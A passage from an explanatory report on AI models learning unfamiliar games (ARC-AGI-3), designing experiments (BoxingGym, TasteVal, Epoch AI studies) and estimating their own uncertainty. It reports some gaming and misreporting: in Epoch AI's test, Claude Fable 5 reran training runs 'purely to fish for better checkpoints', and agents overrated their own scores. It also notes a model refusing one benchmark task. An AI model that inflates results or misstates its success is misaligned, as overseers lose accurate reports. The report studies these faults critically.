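The models could also complete a level without understanding it. When Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59, it wrongly believed that clicking teleported its character, but the level was easy enough that this didn't matter. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus 4.7 turned its mistake into a new rule, that it should click each target to fill it, instead of reconsidering what a click did. It made no further progress. This is a fairly clear failure of belief revision, and the model's success on the first level made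 it worse.

ARC Prize also found that the two models tended to fail in different ways. Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a theory and acted on it confidently, even when it was false. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities but had trouble committing to one. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 correctly identified the mirror effect but then went back to considering whether the game was Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi.

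ARC Prize doesn't say how often each failure occurred, and all the examples come from the easier public games. The examples are still useful because two models that both score below half a percent may need quite different improvements, which the scores alone don't show.

### What the models could remember

Forgetting may have caused some of these failures. In July, OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored so badly and found two likely causes in the Standard harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold only about 40 frames.

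This casts doubt on part of the replay analysis. In ar25, Opus 4.7 discovered at step 227 that it could move the mirror's axis, but then began to invent rules about punching holes. If the harness treated Opus 4.7 as it treated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model had by then lost its reasoning from every previous step and most of the frames it had seen. Having to restart its reasoning on every move could also explain why GPT-5.5 kept reopening questions it had already answered. Not every failure fits this explanation. In ka59, for example, Opus 4.7 formed its false theory within 37 actions.

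OpenAI reran the public games with the two settings it uses in its own products, one that retains private reasoning and one that turns on compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. Neither setting contains advice about games. OpenAI reports a score only for the two settings together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

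The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this 38.3 percent with Claude Opus 5's 30.2 percent. But the first score is from the public games with OpenAI's harness, and the second is from ARC Prize's official table, which excludes those games. The article quotes François Chollet, who designed the benchmark and acknowledges that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if the settings and costs are clear.

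OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra later showed the same pattern on the semi-private games. Across six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers, its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent in the Standard harness and from 96.7 to 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter. On games that the model solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used about half as much text and took less than a third of the time.

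Oddly, GPT-6 Astra scored higher in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort (35.2 percent) than with low effort (17.5 percent). One plausible explanation is that a model without private reasoning works things out in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps, while a model with low effort does some of that work in private, where it is then lost. With no effort, there should be little private reasoning for the adapter to preserve, yet the adapter raised the score from 35.2 to 96.7 percent. Much of the adapter's benefit therefore probably comes from handling the history better.

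It's debatable which harness gives the fairer comparison with people. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the Provider Adapter puts a model in a position more like theirs. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because every model plays under the same conditions, and it thinks a future general intelligence should be able to cope with them. Unlike the adapter, the Standard harness also tests whether a model can judge what it will need later and write it down. This is a metacognitive skill, and the gap between 70.3 and 100 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that it is still imperfect.

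### Harnesses that add tools and procedures

Other harnesses do more than preserve memory. Alexis Fox and colleagues at Duke University built one of the first, which let the model write Python code to search the record of its moves. In a version of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero without this harness and 97.1 percent with it. In another game, bp35, it scored zero either way.

The technical report concludes from this that models can read the grids well enough, since Opus 4.6 could hardly have scored 97.1 percent otherwise. That is reasonable, although code can also make a large grid much easier to read. The report also concludes that harnesses don't carry over to games their designers haven't seen, because the Duke team had built theirs around three other public games. The evidence for this is weaker. The harness worked very well in tr87, which was also new to the team, and bp35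 is so hard that only two people solved it.

A harness called Schema makes the model test its hypotheses. The model writes the rules of each game as a program, checks the program against what it has observed, and uses it to plan its moves. Schema scores about 99 percent on the public games. With NVIDIA's AVO system, Claude Opus 5 scored 100 percent on the public games, up from about 30 percent. That starting score may be ARC Prize's official result for Opus 5 on the semi-private games, which was also about 30 percent. If so, some of the gain is due to the public games being easier.

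High scores on the public games need particular caution because the solutions are available to anyone. The Foundation has even published a harness that gets 100 percent on them by replaying human moves. Schema and AVO may well have learned the games properly, but high scores on games that nobody outside the Foundation has seen would be much stronger evidence.

The competition provides such a result. The fully private games are reserved for it, according to the technical report, and Faisal reports that the team Tufa Labs won with 72.56 percent, using software that runs offline. An earlier entry from the team had won a prize for the best open-source solution up to the end of June. According to ARC Prize (2026), that entry used a small open-source language model that treated each game as a programming problem, writing and running Python as it played. Competitors can design their entries specifically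 for ARC-AGI-3, so their scores are weaker evidence of general ability than those of commercial models. They still show that a system can learn most of these games without a frontier model.

### How GPT-6 Astra played

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. The count includes the actions it took to learn how each level worked, so it can't have explored at length before solving it. ARC Prize found that once the best models understand a game, they usually need about as few actions as people do. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to complete the games.

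A run that uses actions efficiently can still be expensive. The best run with the Standard harness cost $26,098, or about $470 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

GPT-6 Astra's notes help to explain how it kept track of what it had learned. In the Standard harness, it invented a compact notation for each game. In s5i5, in which the player changes the length of coloured mechanisms, it wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each pair is the mechanism's colour. Other notes recorded which cell to click for each operation, or the player's position, direction and turn number. ARC Prize had seen earlier models write similar notes, but GPT-6 Astra's were more precise and contained more information.

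ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which lets the model run code. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the model first wrote a program to find its way through. It added others to handle combat and predict the patrols, and one more to check its predictions against what happened. That last program is a simple form of monitoring, because it reveals when the model's picture of the game is wrong.

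### Was memory the bottleneck?

These results may mean that the models could already learn unfamiliar games but kept forgetting what they had learned. Retained reasoning and compaction together took GPT-6 Astra from 62.7 percent to nearly 100 percent, which supports this reading because neither gives the model a new way to experiment.

Memory can't be the whole explanation. The models themselves must have improved a great deal, because scores also rose within the Standard harness. OpenAI's models went from 0.43 percent in the spring to 62.7 percent in September under much the same handicap, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 81.2 percent in November. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its memory intact, scored 38.3 percent on the easier public games, while GPT-6 Astra scored higher on harder games without the adapter.

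The other interpretation is that hypothesis testing made the difference, whether it came from the harness or the model. With Schema, some of it came from the harness, which prompts the model to write down its theory and test it. The Provider Adapter has no such procedure, so any hypothesis testing in GPT-6 Astra's best runs came from the model itself. It wrote a program to check its predictions, which shows that it can test its own understanding of a game when it has the tools.

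The newer models may also have become better at reading the grids, taking notes or planning ahead, and they may have practised on similar games. The technical report warns that companies can generate huge numbers of similar tasks and train on them, and argues that this probably happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours although the prompt never mentioned it. The Foundation made the private games deliberately different from the public ones to reduce this problem, and it regards GPT-6 Astra's result as real progress towards generalisation. Still, nobody outside the companies knows how familiar the models were with such games by September.

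Failures of memory and belief revision are also harder to tell apart than the two readings imply. A player that forgets why it rejected a theory may well adopt it again, and would then look to an observer as if it doesn't learn from evidence. In AutumnBench, models could always see their full history, so poor performance is less likely to come from lost observations and is better evidence of a problem with reasoning, at least for the models of 2025 and early 2026.

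The original diagnosis therefore no longer holds for this kind of game. The best models are now at least as efficient as people, even if they were less efficient a few months earlier. This doesn't refute the claim that matching people takes better experimentation and belief revision, since the models may have caught up by improving at both.

### What the games don't test

ARC Prize says that its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark has a narrow scope, with deterministic rules and fixed goals. Repeating an action in the same situation always has the same result, so one careful observation can settle a question that would take many repetitions in a noisy world, such as the partly random ones in AutumnBench. Players also know as soon as they have completed a level, whereas players in AutumnBench had to decide for themselves when they had learned enough.

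The ARC-AGI-3 games only partly test belief revision. New levels bring new mechanics, and a player who keeps relying on an old theory will get stuck, as Opus 4.7 did in ka59. But a new level is an obvious sign that something may have changed. AutumnBench's change-detection task gives no such sign, so ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show whether models later than Claude Opus 4.6 have improved at that task.

Two players could also reach the same low action count, and so the same score, in different ways. One might choose very informative experiments, while the other might guess the rules correctly from the first frame because they resemble something in its training. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to look at what each action could have revealed when the player chose it.

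The games test uncertainty estimation the least. Players never have to report how sure they are, and a mistaken belief hurts them only by wasting actions. A badly overconfident model could score 100 percent if its first theories were usually right.

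## Can AI systems choose informative experiments?

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show how well a player chose its experiments, but other tests measure this more directly. In an October 2026 test with a fixed problem and a clear score to improve, the best model needed less than half as much computing time for its experiments as human experts did to reach the same results. A slightly older model, which had to decide for itself what would count as evidence, dropped promising ideas after weak tests and produced research that experts rejected.

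### What an experiment is worth

The expected information gain of an experiment is the entropy of the player's beliefs before it, minus the average entropy after it. For an experiment d with possible results y, and an unknown θ that the player wants to learn,

EIG(d) = H[p(θ)] − E_y H[p(θ | y, d)].

Entropy, H, measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Suppose that one of four switches lights a lamp, and each is equally likely to be the right one. The uncertainty, measured as entropy, is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If a player tries one switch, there is a 1 in 4 chance that the lamp lights, which leaves no uncertainty, and a 3 in 4 chance that it stays dark, which leaves three candidates and log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.585 = 1.19 bits, so the test gives 0.81 bits of information on average. Turning on two switches together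 gives 1 bit, because it always leaves two candidates. Turning on all four gives no information, because the lamp is sure to light. A player who starts with two switches always knows the answer after two tests, while one who tries them one at a time needs 2.25 on average.

Sometimes the best test is to do nothing. If the player thinks there is an even chance that the lamp also comes on by itself once a minute, waiting a minute settles the question and provides 1 bit of information. A player who has never considered this possibility would calculate an expected gain of zero, because the lamp seems certain to stay dark. A player can therefore calculate information gain perfectly and still miss the most useful test, since the calculation covers only the hypotheses the player already has. The no-op in AutumnBench was a test of this kind.

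People don't consistently choose the most informative test either. In a 2015 study of how people investigate small causal systems, Anna Coenen, Bob Rehder and Todd Gureckis found that a mixture of two strategies best described people's choices. One was to choose the test that would best separate the rival hypotheses, and the other was to choose a test that would confirm a hypothesis they already had in mind. People relied more on confirmation under time pressure, and less after it had worked badly for them. Confirmation can be a good strategy. If one of the four switches has a 50 percent chance of being the right one, trying it alone yields a full bit of information.

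In 2018, Neil Bramley and colleagues let people push objects around in a simulated physical world to find out how heavy the objects were or how they attracted one another. People produced evidence that suited the question they were trying to answer. They drew more accurate conclusions than passive observers, and in some cases than people who watched recordings of somebody else's experiments.

### Experiments in simulated worlds

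*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) scored language models by how much information their experiments were expected to yield. It used ten simulated environments built from real scientific models. In one, the language model measures a signal at different places to locate its hidden sources. In another, it offers a simulated person a choice between money now and more money later, to find out how steeply that person discounts the future. The language model can run up to ten experiments.

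Each environment is a probability model, so the team could estimate by simulation how informative any experiment would be. The program picks a possible truth at random and simulates the result. It then divides the probability of that result under this truth by its average probability across many possible truths. It repeats this many times and averages the logarithm of the ratio. In the lamp example, trying one switch always lights the lamp if that switch is the right one, but only a quarter of the time on average. If the lamp lights, the ratio is 4, which gives 2 bits. If it stays dark, the ratio is 4/3, which gives 0.415 bits. Weighting the two by their chances, 1/4 and 3/4, gives 0.81 bits again.

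The team then measured how far each AI system's experiments fell short of the best of 100 random ones, a difference it called regret. The best of 100 is a fairly high standard, though a system could in principle beat it. The calculation uses the correct type of model for each environment, which the system doesn't know, so a system that tests a sensible but false idea may get a poor score for a reasonable experiment.

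GPT-4o had the lowest regret of the six models, which also included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and four smaller open models. It predicted well in several environments too. Qwen2.5-32B predicted well in some environments but chose less informative experiments, so a model that predicts well doesn't always choose experiments well. Telling the models what they were studying often didn't help. In the signal task, for example, a model might assume that the signal faded symmetrically around the centre, and keep that assumption after further experiments. In the task about choosing between money now and money later, GPT-4o's predictions got worse as it ran more experiments.

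GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current models. In two of the ten environments, a language model plays the human participants, so a player partly investigates that model's preferences. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which presents a system that helps a language model calculate which experiment to run, leaves out these two environments. But few other tests of language models score the experiment itself rather than the final answer.

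Another way to judge a model's experiments is to replace them with random ones and measure how much worse the model does. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) allows this comparison in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, such as invisible particles or a force that periodically reverses. In each round, the model chooses the positions, velocities and charges of test particles, and the simulator returns a noisy record of how they moved. At the end, the model must explain the world's physical law in words and write it as a program. To pass, the program must accurately predict new movements, and the explanation must earn at least 90 percent of the marks on an expert-written rubric. In May 2026, the strongest of eleven models passed in about half the worlds.

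In the randomised mode, the simulator chooses where the particles start and everything else stays the same. Open-source models did about as well in this mode as when they chose for themselves, so their own choices helped them little. Wiemann and colleagues conclude that these models lag behind commercial ones both in designing experiments and in drawing conclusions from them. Comparing the two modes can't separate these weaknesses, because a model that can't interpret good data gains nothing from collecting it. A more decisive test would give a weak model the data from experiments chosen by a strong model, much as Bramley's team showed people recordings of others' experiments. If the weak model then did better, its own choices had been limiting its score.

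Even the strongest models consistently failed in worlds with hidden structure. As with the lamp that comes on by itself, no experiment looks useful for finding an invisible particle until the player suspects there is one.

### Exploring when every try counts

Running an experiment often takes time that could have been spent on something that already works. Researchers study this trade-off with bandit problems, named after the slot machine, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and tries to win as much as possible.

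Suppose option A pays out 60 percent of the time and option B 40 percent. A greedy player tries each once, then always picks the one with the better average. In 16 percent of games, A loses its first trial and B wins. The player will then never go back to A, because A's average stays at zero and B's can't fall that low. A standard algorithm called UCB avoids this problem by adding a bonus to the averages of options the player has rarely tried.

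*When Greedy Wins* (2025) cites 2024 research by Krishnamurthy and colleagues in which language models tended to play greedily, and describes this as still a significant hurdle for most models. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models often committed early to a worse option unless the prompt told them to explore, which suggests that they could explore but didn't recognise the need. Even when they explored, they had trouble telling options apart if the payoffs differed as little as in the example of A and B.

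Language models may be better at suggesting what to try than at using the results. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025), models could pick the best action from a record of past results when the problem was small, but did worse on moderately sized problems. They were much more useful when the range of possible actions was huge, because they could suggest a few promising candidates for an ordinary bandit algorithm to test.

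A model can also score well with a flawed strategy. *When Greedy Wins* describes models that learned by trial and reward to imitate UCB and often outperformed it. Some outperformed it using a version of the strategy that could give up on an option too early, after a few poor results. This works well on average in some sets of problems, but it would be a poor way to do science, where a promising idea often fails at first. All three studies date from 2025, before the models that did so well on ARC-AGI-3.

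### Competing with experts on a fixed problem

The best evidence about recent models comes from AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests the choice of experiments separately from programming. The model under test decides what to try next and interprets the results, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs the experiments. It does the same for experiments proposed by human experts. The eight tasks cover problems such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Models are compared with the best expert attempt at each task, from a group of 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

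They measured how much computing time each side needed to reach the same score. A model that takes 20 hours to get where the expert got in 40 has a multiplier of 2. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03 and o1 had 0.07. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.84, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.30, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. (Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but comparing everyone on the other seven gives nearly the same result.)

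The models have improved more in speed than in the quality of their final results. Since December 2025, the best multiplier has doubled about every three months. The quality of the final result, ignoring computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no sign of speeding up.

A high multiplier doesn't prove that a model chose informative experiments. A researcher who already knows a good recipe can get a high score on the first run and learn almost nothing from it. Jaffe and Sherburn tried to prevent this by writing new tasks and keeping them secret, but a model can still draw on what it knows about similar problems. They classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a new component. Most of the stronger submissions combined published methods. The experts' submissions were similar, with 72 percent combining published methods, 20 percent tuning an existing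 recipe, 8 percent modifying a component, and none inventing one.

Another of their tests comes closer to measuring whether models can judge the value of an experiment. If a researcher can confidently predict a result, running the experiment provides little information and the computing time is better spent elsewhere. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the earlier attempts, then divided each error by the typical change from one score to the next. Repeating the last score gave an error of 0.608, while chance variation in training puts the lowest possible error at about 0.21 or slightly higher. The best models closed half of this gap, so they have some idea of what an experiment will show before they run it, but often can't be sure.

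The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time, and it seldom abandoned an idea partway through. Fable 5.1 still had a multiplier of 1.68, but with so few tasks the true figure could be below 1. If it is faster than the experts, this is probably because it has better ideas about what will work, not because it designs more careful tests.

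Models may also depend heavily on a clear score to aim for. In four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the data models could use to check their progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with only four tasks. The experts never tried these harder versions, which would presumably have slowed them down too.

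### Open-ended research

The research group Epoch AI gave models a more open problem, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Each AI agent had 3,000 hours of computing time on training chips and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. The figure fell to 15 percent when Epoch AI accounted for slower training and counted only improvements within the rules. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

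Both models spent some of their budget rerunning almost identical training runs, which let random variation inflate their scores. Repeating a run is a good experiment if the researcher uses all the results to measure chance variation, as the best experts did in Jaffe and Sherburn's test. Keeping only the best result makes noise look like progress. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs of a useless method averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's mean score. The models did this deliberately, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

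Epoch AI did not isolate the choice of experiments, and its follow-up tests suggest that choosing them was not the only problem. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human paper in training, but neither matched its result. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the published method. Fable 5.1 started to implement the same method but gave up after several negative results, even though the method works. Prime Intellect, an AI company, found in its own tests that models differed at every stage, from choosing experiments to running them carefully and interpreting noisy results.

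In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on research that had no fixed score. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model usage to answer each, plus computing time for experiments. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how TabPFN, a model for tables of data, could detect that new data differ from what it expects. Researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the personas paper a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1.

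The agents had no trouble with the engineering, and the reviewers thought their first hypotheses were reasonable, but the agents had difficulty testing them. The personas agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring and to evaluate three methods. It tried the first, saw some basic positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist.

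Many of these rejections rested on small experiments with artificial or hand-picked data. Suppose an idea has an even chance of being right, and a small experiment would detect the effect 30 percent of the time if the idea is right and produce a false positive 5 percent of the time if it is wrong. A negative result lowers the probability only from 50 to 42 percent, and the experiment's expected information gain is 0.09 bits. With the same false positive rate, a larger experiment that detects a real effect 90 percent of the time has an expected gain of 0.62 bits, and a negative result would lower the probability to about 10 percent. The agents treated negative results from small experiments as if they had come from larger ones.

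Poor choice of experiments is therefore a strong candidate for what went wrong, and it fits the reviewers' main objections, which concerned the quality of the experiments and data more than the quantity. But the reviewers also objected that the agents drew conclusions that were too strong, which is a separate fault from choosing bad experiments. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the underlying problem was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to abandon an approach. The study's design may also have contributed, because the agents had to produce a paper and could not just report that they had failed. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, but the faults they found were serious enough that this probably made little difference to their verdicts.

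Claude Opus 4.8 took both kinds of test. Its multiplier of 0.84 in Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks made it nearly as efficient as the best experts, but its research papers were clear rejections. In the fixed tasks, the model was told what counted as progress and got feedback within minutes. In the open-ended projects, it had to decide what evidence would answer the question and how strong that evidence needed to be. The tests differ in other ways, including the software around the model, but the result suggests that a model can be good at searching for a better score without being good at designing a test of an idea.

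Both open-ended studies still gave the models a question to work on. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead asked agents to propose their own research in four areas of AI. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the agents fell well short of human research communities. They were better at identifying the directions a community was working on than at turning these into the concrete approaches it later pursued. However, agreement with what people later published is a debatable standard, because an excellent proposal might be one that nobody else had thought of.

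### Three faults that look alike

When an agent settles on a wrong answer after a few weak experiments, it may have failed to recognize which test would be informative, recognized the right test but not run it, or stopped too early. These failures can leave very similar records, but they need different fixes.

In Wiemann and colleagues' worlds with hidden structure, the agents probably failed to see which test would be informative. A researcher could check by asking the agent, before it acts, what might be going on and what each available test would reveal. If the agent never lists the true explanation, it needs a wider range of hypotheses, and a better method of choosing among tests won't help. The greedy bandit players are a milder case, since just telling them to explore changed how they played.

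The personas agent recognized what it should do, since it planned to evaluate three methods, but it evaluated only one. Both agents in Kirgis and colleagues also received regular feedback from AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the weaknesses that human experts later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they might have responded to further advice about which experiments to run in the same way. Software that held an agent to its plan might help more. The team had already tried a mild version of this, barring the agents from writing their papers for the first 48 hours unless a second agent judged that they had explored enough, but the agents still committed themselves too soon.

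The easiest fault to observe is that both agents stopped too early, leaving more than half of their model budget unspent. But extra time did not help them. When the team extended the deadline by 24 hours, the personas agent spent nine hours testing a new method, which failed. In a repeat of the TabPFN project, GPT-5.6 Sol spent its full $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on moving between hypotheses, but its experiments were also too weak. Longer exploration made no difference to o3 in AutumnBench either.

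An agent may also stop early because it misjudges how much it has learned. In the example of the weak experiment, a negative result leaves the idea with a 42 percent chance of being right, and the larger experiment would still be expected to provide about 0.61 bits of information. If the agent wrongly concludes that the idea has only a 1 percent chance, it will expect only about 0.03 bits from the same experiment and could reasonably move on. The agent could make this mistake even with a perfect method for choosing experiments, because the error is in its estimate of its own uncertainty.

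## Do AI systems know how uncertain they should be?

In tests from the second half of 2026, most models overestimated their own performance, by a few percentage points to about 50. Their estimates were often still informative, because they tended to be higher for tasks the models went on to solve. Models are much better at estimating the probability of events in the world, and the best AI forecasters now match professional forecasters.

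### Measuring confidence

Suppose three systems each give ten answers and get six right. The first assigns 90 percent confidence to every answer, and the second assigns 60 percent. The third assigns 95 percent to its right answers and 85 percent to its wrong ones. The second is perfectly calibrated, but only the third discriminates between right and wrong answers, so anyone who knew its pattern could pick out every mistake.

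Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of calibration. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. With bins ten points wide, the system that always says 90 percent has an ECE of 0.30, and the one that always says 60 percent has an ECE of zero. The system with perfect discrimination scores worst, at 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37, though its confidence is by far the most useful. ECE also depends on the bins. If a single bin covers everything from 80 to 100 percent, that system's score improves to 0.31.

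AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on how the confidence estimates are ranked, so halving all of them would not change the score. A system can also get a decent AUROC just by giving lower confidence on questions that look hard, which an outside observer could do just as well.

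AUROC tends to rise with skill at the task, and psychologists use the ratio meta-d′/d′ to adjust for this. The quantity d′ measures how well a system tells the possible answers apart. In a yes-or-no task it is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. If a system detects 84 percent of real changes and reports a change in 16 percent of the cases without one, its d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2. Meta-d′ is the d′ one would infer from the confidence ratings alone, assuming the ratings were based on all the evidence behind the answers. If this system's meta-d′ is 1, the ratio is 0.5, and the ratings reflect only part of that evidence. As Liu and colleagues explain, a ratio above 1 means that the ratings reflect information that the answers did not. The ratio does not measure calibration, and it is hard to apply to open-ended work such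 as writing software, because it usually requires a fixed set of possible answers.

### Chance and ignorance

One player knows that a cell moves left or right at random. Another knows that it always moves the same way but hasn't seen which. Both should give a 50 percent probability to the next move being left. Seeing a single move removes all of the second player's uncertainty but none of the first's. Statisticians call uncertainty due to chance aleatoric and uncertainty due to ignorance epistemic, and experiments can reduce only the epistemic kind.

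The two add up to the total uncertainty about the next result, y:

H[p(y)] = E_θ H[p(y | θ)] + expected information gain.

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the player knew the true rule, θ. Suppose a player thinks it equally likely that the cell moves at random and that it always moves left. The player should give a left move a 75 percent probability, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the rule would leave 1 bit if the cell moves at random and none if it always moves left, or 0.5 bits on average. The player can expect to learn the other 0.31 bits from watching one move.

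A player that treats random behavior as a pattern it hasn't worked out yet will keep looking for a rule that doesn't exist, as Claude 4 Sonnet probably did with the wandering blue cell in AutumnBench. A player can also make the opposite mistake, dismissing behavior as random and giving up on a rule it could have found. ECE and AUROC use only the stated probability and the outcome, so they can't detect either mistake. A well-calibrated model may therefore still judge poorly whether another experiment is worthwhile.

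### Predicting success before and during a task

Early results were encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, reported that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when these were suitably formatted. Models could also learn to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would get a question right, but these predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of tasks.

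Agents need to predict whether they will succeed at a task, because they have to decide whether to start it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this with models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. The models estimated their chance of success on 1,140 short Python tasks and, separately, attempted them. The study turned off reasoning so that models could not solve a task before giving their estimate. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail (AUROC above 0.5). Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, except in the Claude family.

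In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline nine contracts in a row, earning $1 for each task they solved and losing $1 for each they failed. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. This makes the experiment a good test of whether overconfidence matters. Suppose a model solves 65 percent of the half of the tasks it rates itself most likely to solve. If it accepts only those, it earns 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35) = $0.15 per contract offered. If it rates its chances above 50 percent on every task, it accepts them all and earns nothing on average, even though it can partly tell which tasks it will solve.

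Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose, although its AUROC did not. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. All the models continued to expect success more than half of the time, even after repeated failures. Their decisions were approximately rational given their stated probabilities, so the problem in this experiment was with monitoring, while control worked reasonably well.

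Barkan and colleagues also had ten models estimate their chances after every step of 499 software-repair tasks, each up to 70 steps long. Every Claude Sonnet model grew more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each task. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they would go on to solve, which at first raised their AUROC. Their confidence also rose, more slowly, on tasks they would fail, and their AUROC eventually fell below where it had started. The reasoning models tested, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did no better than the others.

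Estimates made partway through a task are hard to score. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that they should predict whether the whole attempt will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. A long task may have many valid routes, so it makes less sense to ask whether the latest step was correct. The paper also warns against pooling all steps and tasks into one score. If long attempts usually fail, for example, a model could get a good pooled AUROC by lowering its confidence a little at every step, regardless of how the attempt was going. Barkan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing tasks at the same step, but some of the discrimination they found may still come from recognising tasks that look hard.

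Judging performance should be easier after a task than before it, since there is more evidence to use. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a July 2025 study in which Trent Cash and colleagues compared people with chatbots on tasks such as a drawing-recognition game. Both expected to do better than they did. Afterwards, people who had predicted 18 right answers and got 15 would typically estimate that they had got about 16. The chatbots did not adjust their estimates this way. This may be because people remember which items felt difficult, while a chatbot has mainly its own answers to go on, all written with the same fluency.

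### Tests of models from late 2026

These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and later models do not all behave alike. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) compares Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on question answering. On the clean version of the test, Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90–100 percent, averaging 98.5 percent, but got only 82.9 percent right. Fable 5's confidence matched its accuracy much more closely. It gave 97 answers a confidence in the same range, averaging 94.5 percent, and got 94.8 percent of them right. It was overconfident on another 20 answers, which it rated at 80–89 percent but got right only 65 percent of the time.

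From these counts, Fable 5's ECE is about 0.05 and Sol's is about 0.16. Fable 5's confidence also tends to be somewhat higher when it is right, with an AUROC of about 0.72 if we ignore differences within each range. A user can learn almost nothing from Sol's confidence, unless small differences such as 97 versus 99 percent turn out to matter. Both models were more overconfident in a version of the test with buried evidence.

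Agents working on longer tasks also overrated themselves in October. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read a description of a computer terminal task and estimated their chance of success before taking any action. They overestimated it by between 13 points, for GLM-5.2, and 41 points, for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. In *AgentTime* (2026), coding agents rated their finished programs without seeing the hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their scores by about 20 points on average, and their ratings had little relation to their actual scores on each task. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave itself a score in the mid-90s for a program that scored below 50. On one task, two models recognised that the work had gone badly but still guessed about 70 percent, when their real scores were 7 and 14.5.

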